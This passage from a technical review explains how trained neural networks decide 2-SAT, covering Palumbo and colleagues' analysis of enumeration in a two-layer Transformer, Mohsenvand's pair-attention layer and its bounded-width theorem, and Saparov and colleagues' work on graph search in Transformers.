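The first layer parses the formula into clauses. At the second literal of each clause, it brings in the first literal, so the vector at that position represents the whole clause. The second literal is the earliest position where a decoder can do this, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. After the first layer, the model has ten clause vectors, one for each clause.

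The formula (x₁ or x₂)(not x₁ or not x₂) shows why the model can't skip this step. Setting both variables to true makes two literals true, but both are in the first clause, so the second clause is false. Setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false also makes two literals true, one in each clause, so the formula holds. A network that only counted true literals across the formula would not distinguish the two assignments, so the model needs to represent which literals share a clause.

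### Testing the assignments

The second layer evaluates the formula. Palumbo and colleagues traced its decision to 34 neurons in the MLP, each of which activates on formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

With two variables there are only four assignments to test. Take the first three clauses of the four-clause formula from the first section:

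| x₁, x₂ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₂ | x₁ or not x₂ | False clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | true | true | true | 0 |
| true, false | true | false | true | 1 |
| false, true | true | true | false | 1 |
| false, false | false | true | true | 1 |

Suppose the network has one neuron for each row. The neuron for the first row is active because that assignment makes every clause true. The other three are inactive, and the output is "satisfiable". Adding the fourth clause, (not x₁ or not x₂), makes the first neuron inactive too, because the clause is false when both variables are true. The output then changes to "unsatisfiable". The network only checks whether any row makes every clause true, without deriving x₂ from x₁ or looking for a contradiction.

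A single neuron can carry out the test for one row. Neurons of the common ReLU type compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, and output zero if the result is negative. Let f be the number of clauses that a given assignment makes false. A neuron that computes

max(0, 1 − f)

outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The first layer can prepare the inputs by marking, in each clause's vector, which assignments make that clause false. Attention in the second layer can then combine the ten vectors. Attention takes an average, though, so with equal weights on ten clauses the neuron receives f/10 instead of f. It needs a weight of −10 on that average to produce the same output.

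This neuron is idealized, and the trained ones are less tidy. It still shows why two layers are enough for enumeration. The model can test all the assignments at the same time, so extra assignments require more neurons but no extra layers.

Each of the 32 assignments to five variables can be written as a five-letter string. For example, TFTFF sets x₁ and x₃ to true and the other three variables to false. The clause (x₁ or x₂) is false under the eight assignments that start with FF, because the other three variables can take any values. Every clause on two distinct variables likewise rules out eight assignments. A formula is unsatisfiable when its clauses together rule out all 32, and the four-clause formula above does so with no overlap. The trained model's 34 important neurons are close in number to the 32 assignments they have to cover, but neurons and assignments do not match one to one.

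### Two descriptions of the same neurons

To turn this into a program they could test, Palumbo and colleagues had to specify when each of the 34 neurons is on. They did so in two ways, both based on which assignments satisfy the formula.

In the simpler description, each neuron has a list of assignments and is on whenever at least one of them satisfies the formula, so its rule is a disjunction (an OR) over the list. In the other description, each neuron has a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next. A tree can express conditions that a disjunction can't, such as "on if the first assignment satisfies the formula and the second does not".

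In both versions, the program first extracts the clauses, then uses the neuron descriptions to set 34 on-or-off values, and answers "satisfiable" if any value is on. In their slides, Palumbo and colleagues call the second part of the algorithm "approximate brute-force evaluation". The parser is simple, and most of the approximation comes from the neuron descriptions.

### Comparing the program with the model

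The four axioms test whether this program matches the model at each stage, using the two maps between activations and symbols. For the 34 neurons, the map to symbols can simply record a neuron as on if its activation is high enough.

| Axiom | What the experimenter runs | What has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | one program stage, starting from symbols read out of the model | the stage's result and the symbols read from the model after that stage |
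| Prefix equivalence | the program from the formula up to that stage | the program's result and the symbols read from the model after that stage |
| Component replaceability | the model, with one stage replaced by the program's version | the final answer and the unmodified model's answer |
| Prefix replaceability | the program up to that stage, then the rest of the model | the final answer and the unmodified model's answer |

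To test component equivalence at the stage that sets the 34 neurons, for example, the experimenter reads the clauses from the model's first layer, applies the descriptions to them, and compares the predicted neuron values with the real ones. The test for prefix equivalence instead uses clauses that the program has parsed from the text, so any parsing error would also count. Neither test changes anything inside the model.

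In the replaceability tests, the experimenter does intervene, setting the neurons to the values the program predicts and letting the model's own output layer finish the computation. The experimenter then checks the result against the model's original answer rather than the correct one, because a good description of the model should reproduce its mistakes.

A powerful map, like a powerful probe, could do the computation itself. It could find paths in the implication graph even if the model had not, and a second map could turn those paths into whatever activations produce the right answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that, without restrictions on the maps, the axioms can't distinguish between interpretations that compute equivalent things. The case for enumeration therefore depends on the maps being simple. A map that only records whether a neuron is on can do very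 little of the model's computation.

### The simpler description predicts the answer better

Palumbo and colleagues estimated how often the program and the model disagree, and reported upper limits that hold with 95 percent confidence. The limits for the neurons and for the final answer point in opposite directions:

| What has to agree | Decision trees | Disjunctions only |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the neurons | about 0.18 | about 0.31 |
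| The final answer | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The disjunctions are worse at predicting which neurons are on, but make fewer errors in the answer. This is because the lists for the 34 neurons together contain all 32 assignments. The program answers "satisfiable" if any neuron is on, which happens exactly when at least one of the 32 assignments satisfies the formula, so the program is correct by definition. It can disagree with the model only where the model is wrong, on about 0.24 percent of formulas. The limit of 0.003 is roughly that error rate plus a margin for sampling.

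We can therefore learn almost nothing about the neurons from the low error in the final answer. The program would give the same answers if we shuffled the assignments among the 34 lists at random, or if we put all 32 in one neuron's list and left the others empty. The implication-graph method would also agree with the model just as often, because every correct algorithm gives the same answer to every formula.

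The decision trees follow the real neurons more closely but leave gaps in the coverage. None of them treats TFTFF or TTTFT as a satisfying assignment. Consider a formula that contains these six clauses:

(x₁ or x₂)(x₁ or not x₂)(not x₁ or not x₂)(not x₁ or x₃)(not x₁ or not x₄)(not x₁ or not x₅).

The first two clauses force x₁ to be true, and the other four then fix the remaining variables, so TFTFF is the only solution. Four more clauses, all true under this assignment, bring the formula to the right length for the model. The program with decision trees misses the solution and answers "unsatisfiable", while the program with disjunctions correctly answers "satisfiable".

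These gaps matter only for formulas with no other solution, but they could account for most of the difference between the two programs. If a third of the satisfiable formulas had exactly one solution, spread evenly over the 32 assignments, missing two assignments would cause errors on about 1 percent of the balanced dataset, which is also the difference between the limits for the final answer.

Evidence about how the model works therefore has to come mainly from the state of the neurons, where the errors are much larger. The disjunctions' error of 0.31 may be even higher on satisfiable formulas. On an unsatisfiable formula, the disjunctions always predict that all 34 neurons are off. If the real neurons are also off, as the enumeration account requires, nearly all the mismatches occur on satisfiable formulas. These make up half the dataset, so the disjunctions could mispredict the state on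 up to 62 percent of them. The corresponding figure for the decision trees would be about 36 percent.

However, the test is strict, because two states count as unequal if even one of their 34 on-or-off values differs. If errors were independent across neurons, each disjunction could be right on about 97 percent of satisfiable formulas and the full state would still be wrong on 62 percent. The descriptions may therefore describe most individual neurons well but fail to capture how they behave together. I would give more weight to the decision trees here, because their better match to the neurons can't come from restating the definition of satisfiability.

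 The trees still have errors of their own, and some of what the neurons do remains unexplained.

### Why the activations need amplifying

The replaceability tests show another mismatch, because Palumbo and colleagues have to amplify the neurons that are on when they turn the program's on-or-off values back into activations. Without amplification, the limit on the error is 0.249 or 0.135, depending on which descriptions they use.

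These errors are large, given that a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would be wrong on only half of the formulas. If the signals are too weak, the errors should mostly be satisfiable formulas that the model now labels unsatisfiable. An error of 0.249 would then mean that the model mislabels about half of the satisfiable formulas, and an error of 0.135 that it mislabels more than a quarter.

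The likely reason is that the program uses an OR while the model's output layer adds up activations. Suppose the output layer needs a total of at least 1.5 to answer "satisfiable". A neuron might have an activation of 2 when its assignment is the only solution, and two neurons might have activations of 1 each when there are two solutions. The total is 2 in both cases, so the model is right. The program records only whether each neuron is on. If the map back to activations replaces every "on" with a typical value of 1.3, the formula with two solutions reaches 2.6, but the formula with one solution reaches only 1.3 and is wrongly classified as unsatisfiable. Replacing every "on" with 2 fixes this.

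Amplification therefore makes the output layer behave like the OR in the program. This shows that a strong signal from the right neurons is enough to produce "satisfiable". But the unmodified model also uses how active each neuron is. It takes a weighted vote and compares the result to a threshold, which the program simplifies to "any active neuron means satisfiable".

A more specific intervention could test the account neuron by neuron. Silencing the neurons that respond to TFTFF should change the answer for the formula above, which has no other solution, but not for formulas that neurons for other assignments still respond to.

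### Enumeration and the size of the problem

Despite these errors, the evidence supports enumeration much better than the implication-graph method. The neurons respond to whole assignments, and descriptions in terms of assignments predict most of their behaviour. The account does not require the model to join two implications into a longer one.

Enumeration also doesn't use the structure that makes 2-SAT easy. It works the same way on 3-SAT, except that a clause with three literals on distinct variables rules out four of the 32 assignments instead of eight. With a parser for longer clauses, the same kind of second layer could decide 3-SAT formulas with five variables. The model's high accuracy on 2-SAT is therefore not evidence that it learned the efficient algorithm for 2-SAT.

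The number of assignments doubles with each added variable. With one neuron per assignment, ten variables would need 1,024 neurons and twenty would need more than a million, while the implication graph for twenty variables has only 40 vertices. Five variables need only 32 neurons, so nothing in training favored a method that is more efficient only on larger formulas.

The model's depth may also have favoured enumeration. A formula with five variables has an implication graph with ten vertices, and the doubling method from the first section would need up to four rounds to cover the graph's longest chains. The known construction uses two layers per round, so it would not fit in this two-layer model. A shallower version might work for such small graphs, but enumeration fits easily. A deeper model trained on the same formulas might learn a different algorithm.

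Testing the model on larger formulas also could not show whether it had learned a more general method. A sixth variable would require a token that was absent from training, and an eleventh clause would make the formula longer than those in training. Failure on such inputs could come from the parser or the unfamiliar tokens as easily as from the limits of enumeration.

Palumbo and colleagues analysed one trained model on formulas of one fixed size. Another training run could distribute the assignments differently among the model's neurons, and a larger model or a mixture of formula sizes could lead to a different algorithm. Enumeration can't be the only way for an attention-based network to decide 2-SAT, because one with attention over pairs of variables handles formulas with 500 variables, which have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible assignments.

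## An attention layer over pairs of variables that decides 2-SAT far beyond its training sizes

Mostafa Mohsenvand at the MIT Media Lab built the network that handles 500 variables. Mohsenvand (2026) first posted the preprint as *Attention Is Only as Good as Its Witnesses*, and a later version, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026), contains the satisfiability experiment. The training formulas had at most 16 variables, and the only training signal was whether each formula was satisfiable.

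### A vector for every pair of items

A standard Transformer holds one vector per token, whereas Mohsenvand's layer holds a 128-number vector for every ordered pair of items. For a 2-SAT formula, the items are the variables, the clauses and one extra item used to read out the answer. At the start, each pair's vector contains only what the formula directly specifies about those two items.

To update the pair (x, y), the layer checks each possible third item z. It applies one learned test to (x, z) and another to (z, y). If both tests pass for at least one z, a bit for (x, y) turns on and stays on. The layer has 64 channels that work this way, each with its own two tests. Another 64 channels count how many items pass and compare the counts. The same layer then runs again on the result.

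This suits 2-SAT because two implications that share a literal combine into a third. In (not x₁ or x₂)(not x₂ or x₃), the first clause rules out x₁ true with x₂ false, and the second rules out x₂ true with x₃ false. If x₁ were true and x₃ false, neither value of x₂ would satisfy both clauses, so the layer can rule out that combination for the pair (x₁, x₃), which is the same as recording the implication x₁ → x₃.

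Now take a chain of eight implications, which starts at x₁ and ends at its negation:

(not x₁ or x₂)(not x₂ or x₃)(not x₃ or x₄)(not x₄ or x₅)(not x₅ or x₆)(not x₆ or x₇)(not x₇ or x₈)(not x₈ or not x₁).

| After loop | Longest chain covered | Implications needed for the next join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | x₁ → x₂, x₂ → x₃, and so on up to x₈ → not x₁ |
| 1 | 2 steps | x₁ → x₃, x₃ → x₅, x₅ → x₇, x₇ → not x₁ |
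| 2 | 4 steps | x₁ → x₅, x₅ → not x₁ |
| 3 | 8 steps | x₁ → not x₁ |

After three loops the layer can derive that x₁ must be false, which is not a contradiction by itself. But if the formula also contains (x₁ or x₉)(x₁ or not x₉), then not x₁ implies x₉ and x₉ implies x₁, so x₁ must also be true. The layer computes this two-step chain in the first loop. Since x₁ cannot be both true and false, the formula is unsatisfiable.

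The reach doubles because each loop joins two chains that earlier loops built. If each loop extended a chain by only one clause, it would take seven loops here and 510 for a chain of 511 steps. With doubling, the 511-step chain takes nine.

This is the doubling method from the first section, except that the architecture now provides both the table of pairs and the operation of joining entries through a third item. The looped Transformer in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof had to use padding tokens as its working space. The model here still has to learn what to record about each pair, which entries to join and what counts as a contradiction.

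### Three ways ordinary attention fails on larger inputs

Mohsenvand separates three causes of failure when inputs grow, each with its own remedy.

The first is *dispersion*. Softmax gives an item with score s a weight proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a constant called the *temperature*. Suppose the right item's score divided by T is 5 higher than every other item's. Among 16 items it gets 91 percent of the weight, but among 1,000 it gets only 13 percent, because the many small weights add up. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that attention must spread out this way in any network built only from MLPs and softmax attention, if its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and the temperature is above zero. The right item can keep half of the weight only if its lead grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

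Mohsenvand demonstrates this with the card game SET, where the network has to decide whether two of the cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. Six networks trained on tables of 8 cards (28 pairs) were right 72 percent of the time on tables of 364 (66,066 pairs). With the temperature at zero, the same weights were right 99.8 percent of the time.

At zero temperature, only the best score and the number of items that tie for it matter. The layer computes both directly, so the temperature doesn't need adjusting for input size. In 2-SAT, these computations reduce to the pass-or-fail tests described above, where one item that passes both tests is enough, however many others fail. A pass-or-fail test has no slope that training can use, so Mohsenvand updates the weights with the slope of a smooth curve but computes the output with the exact test.

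Ordinary attention can also avoid dispersion in some cases. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) shows for several classes of formal languages that soft attention can effectively focus on a subset of positions, with temperature scaling or unbounded positional embeddings.

The second failure, *resolution*, remains at zero temperature because the scores themselves are slightly wrong. Mohsenvand trained softmax networks to pick the item with the highest priority from sets of at most 16, where each item also belongs to one of ten classes. The learned scores rose with priority, but each class had a small fixed error, and these errors differed between classes by 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the priority range. These differences hardly matter among 16 items, but among 4,096, neighbouring priorities are only about 0.02 percent of the range apart, and the networks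 picked correctly 36 percent of the time even at zero temperature. To fix this, the layer can compare the priorities directly and pass on only which one is larger. A network built this way picked correctly on at least 99.95 percent of sets at every size up to 16,384.

These softmax networks scored up to 18.5 percentage points lower than the published ones on the same task, so they may make softmax look worse than it is. The explanation is better supported, because the class errors alone predict each network's accuracy at 4,096 items to within half a percentage point on average.

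*Carried error*, the third failure, affects looped networks that pass real numbers from one loop to the next. One such network was trained on depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each branch to its end. At the depths used in training, it scored the right answer about 15 above the best wrong answer. At greater depths, this margin fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. Mohsenvand's remedy rebuilds the state in every loop from the original input and a set of on-or-off bits, which can't drift. In all three training runs, the version with this change was right on every node of the official test graphs, while the version that carried real numbers was right on 97, 76 and 88 percent. The two versions also differ in how they handle the nodes' positions, so the rebuilding may not account for the whole gain.

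Each remedy's contribution on 2-SAT is hard to determine. The remedy for resolution should matter little, because a 2-SAT formula contains no priorities or other numbers to compare. The other two may well be essential, but every network that Mohsenvand trained on 2-SAT had both. No control used soft attention or carried real numbers, so the pair table alone could be responsible for most of the success.

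### Training on 16 variables and testing on 500

Half of the formulas in each test set were satisfiable. Half of the test formulas came in matched pairs, built so that the unsatisfiable formula contained a contradiction at a known depth. In formulas with 500 variables, the hardest contradictions were 256 to 511 implications deep, compared with at most 16 in training. The network had no access to the order of the variables or clauses, so it could not rely on how a formula was written.

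Mohsenvand trained three networks with the final settings, changing only the random seed. Two classified every 500-variable formula correctly, and the third missed one. Its accuracy of 99.22 percent implies a test set of only 128 formulas, so a network with no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even so, all three networks did far better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and surface statistics are unlikely to separate matched pairs with contradictions this deep.

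The number of loops the networks needed is the best evidence about the algorithm. They first got every formula right after 6 loops with 24 variables, 8 with 64, 9 to 10 with 256, and 10 to 12 with 500. The depth of the deepest contradictions grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables, so each doubling of depth required about one more loop. A network that extended its chains one clause at a time would have needed hundreds of loops.

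This evidence is only behavioural, as Mohsenvand reports no probes or interventions on the 2-SAT networks. One experiment trained a block restricted to the form of the hand-built construction, with the aim of checking whether its weights matched the intended rules. None of the five runs did better than chance, so there was no learned solution to check.

Earlier runs with other settings show that the architecture doesn't guarantee doubling:

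| Loops during training, at the largest size | Peak learning rate | Accuracy at 500 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 0.001 | 55.47% |
| 9 to 12 | 0.0003 | 67.97% |
| 7 to 8 | 0.0003 | 100%, 99.22%, 100% |

The network in the first row found contradictions up to about 24 to 31 implications deep and classified formulas with deeper ones as satisfiable. Running it for more loops did not help, so it can't have been extending its chains steadily with each loop. It would have this limit if it used separate bits for chains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and had no further bits. This is a guess, because nobody has reported analyzing the network's weights.

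Mohsenvand attributes the difference to the loop budget. With spare loops, a network can solve all its training formulas using a rule that fails on larger ones, whereas a tight budget favours doubling. The second row supports this, because lowering the learning rate helped but was not enough. However, the first two settings were run only once each, and another seed might have given a different result.

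### Bounded width

Mohsenvand also gives a theorem about which *constraint problems* such a layer can decide. In these problems, every variable takes one of a finite set of values, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies every constraint.

The layer's joining step generalizes to a local check. Given values for two variables x and y, the check tests every third variable z. If some z has no value compatible with both choices, the check rules out that combination. It repeats this until nothing changes. If some variable then has no values left, the problem has no solution.

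But a problem can pass every local check and still have no solution. A type of problem has *bounded width* if checks on groups of some fixed size always give the right answer. Libor Barto had already proved that checking pairs of variables through a third variable is enough for any such type.

Mohsenvand proves that, for constraints between two variables, a pair layer can decide a type of problem at every size if and only if that type has bounded width. The set of values and the list of constraint types must be finite and fixed, and the network must not receive names or positions for its items. For types with bounded width, the proof constructs a layer that runs the local check. With two possible values per variable, this layer needs 16 channels, and the same weights work at every size. No weights suffice for a type without bounded width, even with unlimited loops or a different network for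 each size.

That second half relies on earlier work in logic by Atserias, Bulatov and Dawar. For any fixed group size, they constructed a solvable problem and an unsolvable one that the Weisfeiler-Leman test on groups of that size cannot distinguish. Peltonen and Wattenhofer did much the same for 3-SAT.

2-SAT has bounded width because the local check finds every implication that follows from a chain. As the first section showed, a satisfying assignment exists if no variable both implies its negation and is implied by it. Two-colouring is the problem of deciding whether each node of a graph can take one of two colours so that neighbours always differ. Two nodes must match if a path with an even number of edges joins them, and must differ if the number is odd. A graph that cannot be two-coloured has a cycle of odd length, and joining paths around that cycle eventually forces a node to differ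 from itself. Mohsenvand trained the layer on two-colouring with graphs of at most 32 nodes, and three runs were right on every 500-node graph tested.

Parity equations over three variables do not have bounded width. Each one specifies whether the number of true variables among three is even or odd. With 0 for false, 1 for true and addition modulo 2, four such equations are

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0
x₁ + x₄ + x₅ = 0
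x₂ + x₄ + x₆ = 0
x₃ + x₅ + x₆ = 1.

Every variable appears twice, so the left-hand sides add up to 0, while the right-hand sides add up to 1, and the system has no solution. But if we fix any two variables in an equation, the third can still take the value that makes the equation hold. The local check therefore never rules out any combination, and the contradiction appears only when we add all four equations.

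Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove variables, decides these systems quickly at any size, so computational hardness is not the obstacle. Elimination works because it can hold equations with many variables at once, whereas the pair layer records only facts about two items at a time.

Mohsenvand tested the prediction on equations built from two small graphs. With 20 random settings of the weights, the layer gave exactly the same output for solvable and unsolvable systems after every loop. The main text attributes this result to a trained layer, but the measurement used untrained layers. The hand-built layer that runs the local check also accepted every unsolvable parity system it received.

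Giving each item a position removes the theoretical barrier, because the network can then tell all the items apart. Mohsenvand trained a network with positions on parity, using graphs of 4 to 8 nodes. It was right on 46 percent of its training problems, which is no better than guessing. The theorem does not explain this failure, which is one of learning.

The theorem also has a consequence for 3-SAT, which Mohsenvand does not discuss. Four clauses can express a parity equation. For example, x + y + z = 1 is equivalent to

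(x or y or z)(x or not y or not z)(not x or y or not z)(not x or not y or z),

because each clause rules out one of the four assignments with an even number of true variables. A layer that decided every 3-SAT formula could therefore decide every system of parity equations, which is impossible for a pair layer without positions. Unlike the limits in the first section, this one does not depend on P and NP being different.

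With three variables per constraint, the layer needs an extra item for each constraint, and Mohsenvand only sketches one step of the impossibility proof for that case. The impossibility result is about deciding all formulas at every size, so it doesn't rule out good accuracy on random 3-SAT, where Peltonen and Wattenhofer found that this kind of symmetry is rarely a problem.

### Proofs for individual trained layers

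Neither the bounded-width theorem nor the tests on 500 variables prove that a trained 2-SAT network is correct at every problem size. Mohsenvand does give such proofs for other layers of the same type, most of them trained to answer questions about family relations.

These layers work alongside a language model with frozen weights. The model reads sentences about who is whose parent, and the layer decides whether one person is an ancestor of another. The layer keeps only three bits per pair, and by design, turning on one bit can never prevent another from turning on. A finite table can therefore list which tests pass for every possible input pattern and set of bits. A program can examine the whole table, and two checks are enough.

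The first check shows that the layer never wrongly outputs "yes". When the correct answer is "no", the people in the text can be divided into two groups. One contains the first person and that person's descendants, and the other contains everyone else, including the second person. One small template contains a representative of each kind of person and statement. Every text with the answer "no" maps onto this template, and by induction no pair in the text gains a bit that its counterpart in the template lacks. So if the layer outputs "no" on the template, it outputs "no" on every such text.

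The second check proves that the layer always reaches a "yes" in time. The program looks for a set of bits that a single parent link produces, and that a longer chain produces whenever both of its halves do. If it finds one, a chain of any length L succeeds after about log₂ L loops, plus a small constant. Some layers needed a more general form of this argument, which Mohsenvand extended three times after seeing which layers it missed. The extensions only add ways to complete a valid proof.

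Of 28 training runs, 23 learned their task and passed both checks. Three of the 23 had learned to order people by age instead of ancestry. For nine of the 23, the proof assistant Lean also verified the argument. The guarantee assumes that the statements contain no cycles, that the question names two different people and that the layer receives the right input bits from the language model. The checks rejected the other five runs, which had failed to learn. One of those five answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when left running until its bits stopped changing, but it needed two loops per statement and so did not finish within its loop limit on longer chains.

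No comparable proof exists for the 2-SAT networks. Their standard design has 64 permanent bits per pair instead of three, giving 2⁶⁴ combinations for each input pattern, and their tests may respond negatively to bits that are on. The whole table is too large to list, although a cleverer proof might not have to list it. One of the three networks made a single error at 500 variables, so it is not correct at every size within the chosen number of loops.

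### Cost, architecture and independent checks

A pair table takes a lot of computation. With 500 variables there are at least 501 items before counting the clauses, and so more than 250,000 pairs. Each channel has to combine every pair with every possible third item, which makes over 125 million combinations per loop. The work grows with the cube of the number of items, whereas ordinary attention grows with the square. The classical 2-SAT algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so the network has no advantage as a way of solving 2-SAT.

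The model also differs greatly from a standard Transformer. It receives a table of relations instead of a sequence of tokens, and it uses exact tests and counts instead of softmax weights. The experiment shows that yes-or-no answers can be enough to learn a rule that works far beyond the training sizes, provided the architecture makes that rule easy to express. It is much weaker evidence about what a standard Transformer would learn from the same formulas, since standard Transformers have trouble even finding paths in graphs.

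The work is a preprint by a single author, Mohsenvand, who directed AI systems that wrote the code, the proofs and drafts of the text. Outside checking is therefore more important than usual, particularly for the new parts of the bounded-width theorem, which the Lean proofs do not cover. Mohsenvand has released the code and the trained 2-SAT networks, and the supplement lists the forecasts made before each run, including the many that failed. The forecast for the first 2-SAT run, for instance, was a 50 percent chance of reaching at least 99 percent accuracy at 500 variables. No replication or published reply from another group is yet known.

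## Chaining rules and finding paths in graphs

Mohsenvand's pair layer has a built-in operation for joining two implications. A standard Transformer has to learn that operation, and several groups have looked for it in models trained on an easier task than 2-SAT, which is to work out what follows from some facts and a list of if-then rules.

### Rules as edges

The rule "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded" has one premise and one conclusion, so we can draw it as an arrow from "mammal" to "warm-blooded", as in the implication graph for 2-SAT. A second rule, "if Alice is warm-blooded, then Alice can shiver", adds an arrow from "warm-blooded" to "can shiver". If Alice is a mammal, we can prove that she can shiver by following the two arrows. The proofs from one starting fact are exactly the paths from that fact in this graph.

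This correspondence fails for rules with several premises. Take the rules A → D, B → E and (D and E) → F. F follows from A and B together but from neither alone, so a table of what each single fact implies omits it, and any method that joins paths end to end also fails to find it. The standard remedy is *forward chaining*, which starts with the known facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises are all known, and repeats until nothing new appears. If A and B are known, the first round adds D and E, and the second adds F. Each rule can be written as a clause with exactly one unnegated literal, such as (not D or not E or F) for the third rule, and forward chaining is unit propagation on these clauses.

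A conventional program solves both problems quickly, but they differ in how much of the work can run in parallel. Path finding is in NL, so a transformer with about log n layers and padding can solve it. Deriving facts from rules with several premises is among the hardest problems in P, so a transformer with the same number of layers can't solve it for every input size unless TC¹ = P.

### Search problems without shortcuts

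In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers to find paths in graphs. The input lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, in random order, followed by a start vertex and a goal. The model must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. A path always exists, so the hard part is choosing which edge to follow from the start. In the example with Alice, "mammal" might also lead to "has fur" and from there to "sheds", where the path ends. The right answer is "warm-blooded", and finding it requires looking two steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues call this distance the *lookahead*, which is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is smaller.

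Random graphs are poor training material for this because most have a lookahead of 1 or 2. In a sample of ten million, lookaheads above 6 hardly ever occurred. Saparov and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that takes the lookahead L as an input. It first builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then adds one or more wrong branches of about the same length. The graph still allows a shortcut at this point, because the start is the only vertex without an incoming edge and every other vertex has exactly one. To remove the shortcut, the generator adds a chain that leads into the start and further vertices with up to three parents and three children each. Finally, it shuffles the vertex names. The *balanced* training set contains every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often.

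They compared it with two simpler training sets, one of random graphs and one of star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of equal length run outwards from the start vertex. All graphs had at most 41 vertices, and each six-layer model trained on 883 million examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples, which came from the balanced generator in the last four columns.

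| Training set | Random graphs | Stars | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 99 | 81 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars | 65 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

The first and third models both score 99 percent on random graphs, but only the third can search. The first model's accuracy falls from 93 percent at lookahead 4 to 26 percent at lookahead 5. It rises to about 50 percent at longer lookaheads, but not because the model searches better. A graph with 41 vertices has room for only two branches of 20 edges, so a random guess between them would be right half the time.

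When Saparov and colleagues repeated the training with each edge written as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", the models learned in much the same way.

### Sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues propose that a successful model searches from every vertex at once. The vector at each vertex's token holds the set of vertices reachable from that vertex within some number of steps. In each layer, attention copies the set from a vertex at the edge of the current set, and the model stores the union of the two sets.

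Take a chain of eight edges, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8 → 9. If every merge is as large as possible, vertex 1 can reach the end in four layers:

| Layer | Set at vertex 1 before the layer | Set copied into it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | {2}, from vertex 2 | {1, 2} |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {2, 3}, from vertex 2 | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {3, 4, 5}, from vertex 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, from vertex 5 | {1, 2, …, 9} |

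The first layer reads the edges, and each later layer doubles the distance covered, as in the pair layer for 2-SAT. But here a single vector has to hold the whole set of vertices reachable from a given vertex, instead of there being one vector for each pair. For a question with start 1 and goal 9, the model can then pick the neighbour of vertex 1 whose set contains 9. The sets can equally well hold the vertices from which a given vertex is reachable.

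Saparov and colleagues looked for this algorithm in a trained model by reconstructing its computation on one input at a time. In the last layer, they first set each attention weight in turn to zero or to a large value. If the score of the model's answer fell by more than a threshold, they marked that attention operation as important. They then worked back through the earlier layers in the same way, marking operations that affected either the answer or the important operations in the last layer.

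Next they tested what each important operation depends on. They replaced one vertex name in the input with an unused name, or erased the information about one position, while holding the earlier attention patterns fixed. If the match between the query and the key changed enough, they counted the operation as relying on that name or position. Finally they went through the layers from first to last and kept an operation only if earlier operations they had already kept supplied the information it needed. The result is a graph of how information moves from the input to the answer.

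The analysis covered 2,000 inputs. An input counted as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that vertex's information to the final token. The algorithm explained almost all inputs in the trained models and did not appear in an untrained one.

This method gives causal evidence about individual operations, but less about the model as a whole. Saparov and colleagues discarded operations that were neither merges nor copies from vertices connected to the start or goal. They report no test of whether the model's answer stays the same when everything except the merges is disabled. They acknowledge that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics.

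A separate count gives more direct evidence of the doubling. For each vertex on the path, the model trained on lookaheads up to 20 copied information mainly from the vertex one step earlier in layers 1 and 2, two steps earlier in layer 3 and four steps earlier in layer 4. These distances match the table, with the search running backwards from the goal. The pattern was less regular in the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, where some layers apparently searched backwards and others forwards.

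Merges were also often smaller than they could have been. If vertex 1 in the example copied from vertex 4 in the last layer instead of vertex 5, its set would end at 8 and miss the goal. Training does little to discourage small merges, since six layers could in principle cover 32 edges and the longest lookahead in training was 20. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain the last row of the earlier table, where the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 still got 96 percent right at 14 but only 84 percent at 15, as one would expect if it had learned merges just large enough for its training examples.

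### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Learning became much less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing maximum size, with 14 random seeds for each size, and counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5 percent accuracy on the training distribution. After 236 million examples, the share of successful runs fell towards zero for the largest graphs. Too few layers can't be the reason, because eight layers of perfect doubling would cover 128 edges.

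Making the models larger did not fix the problem. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger models sooner reached a plateau where they had learned only part of the task, but the number of examples they needed to get past it had no clear relation to their size. Decoders with the position encoding common in current language models behaved the same way.

The effect of more data is less clear. The generator produced new examples throughout training, so a lack of variety didn't cause the failures. But the comparison across sizes stopped at 236 million examples, while the successful models trained on 41-vertex graphs had seen 883 million. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training.

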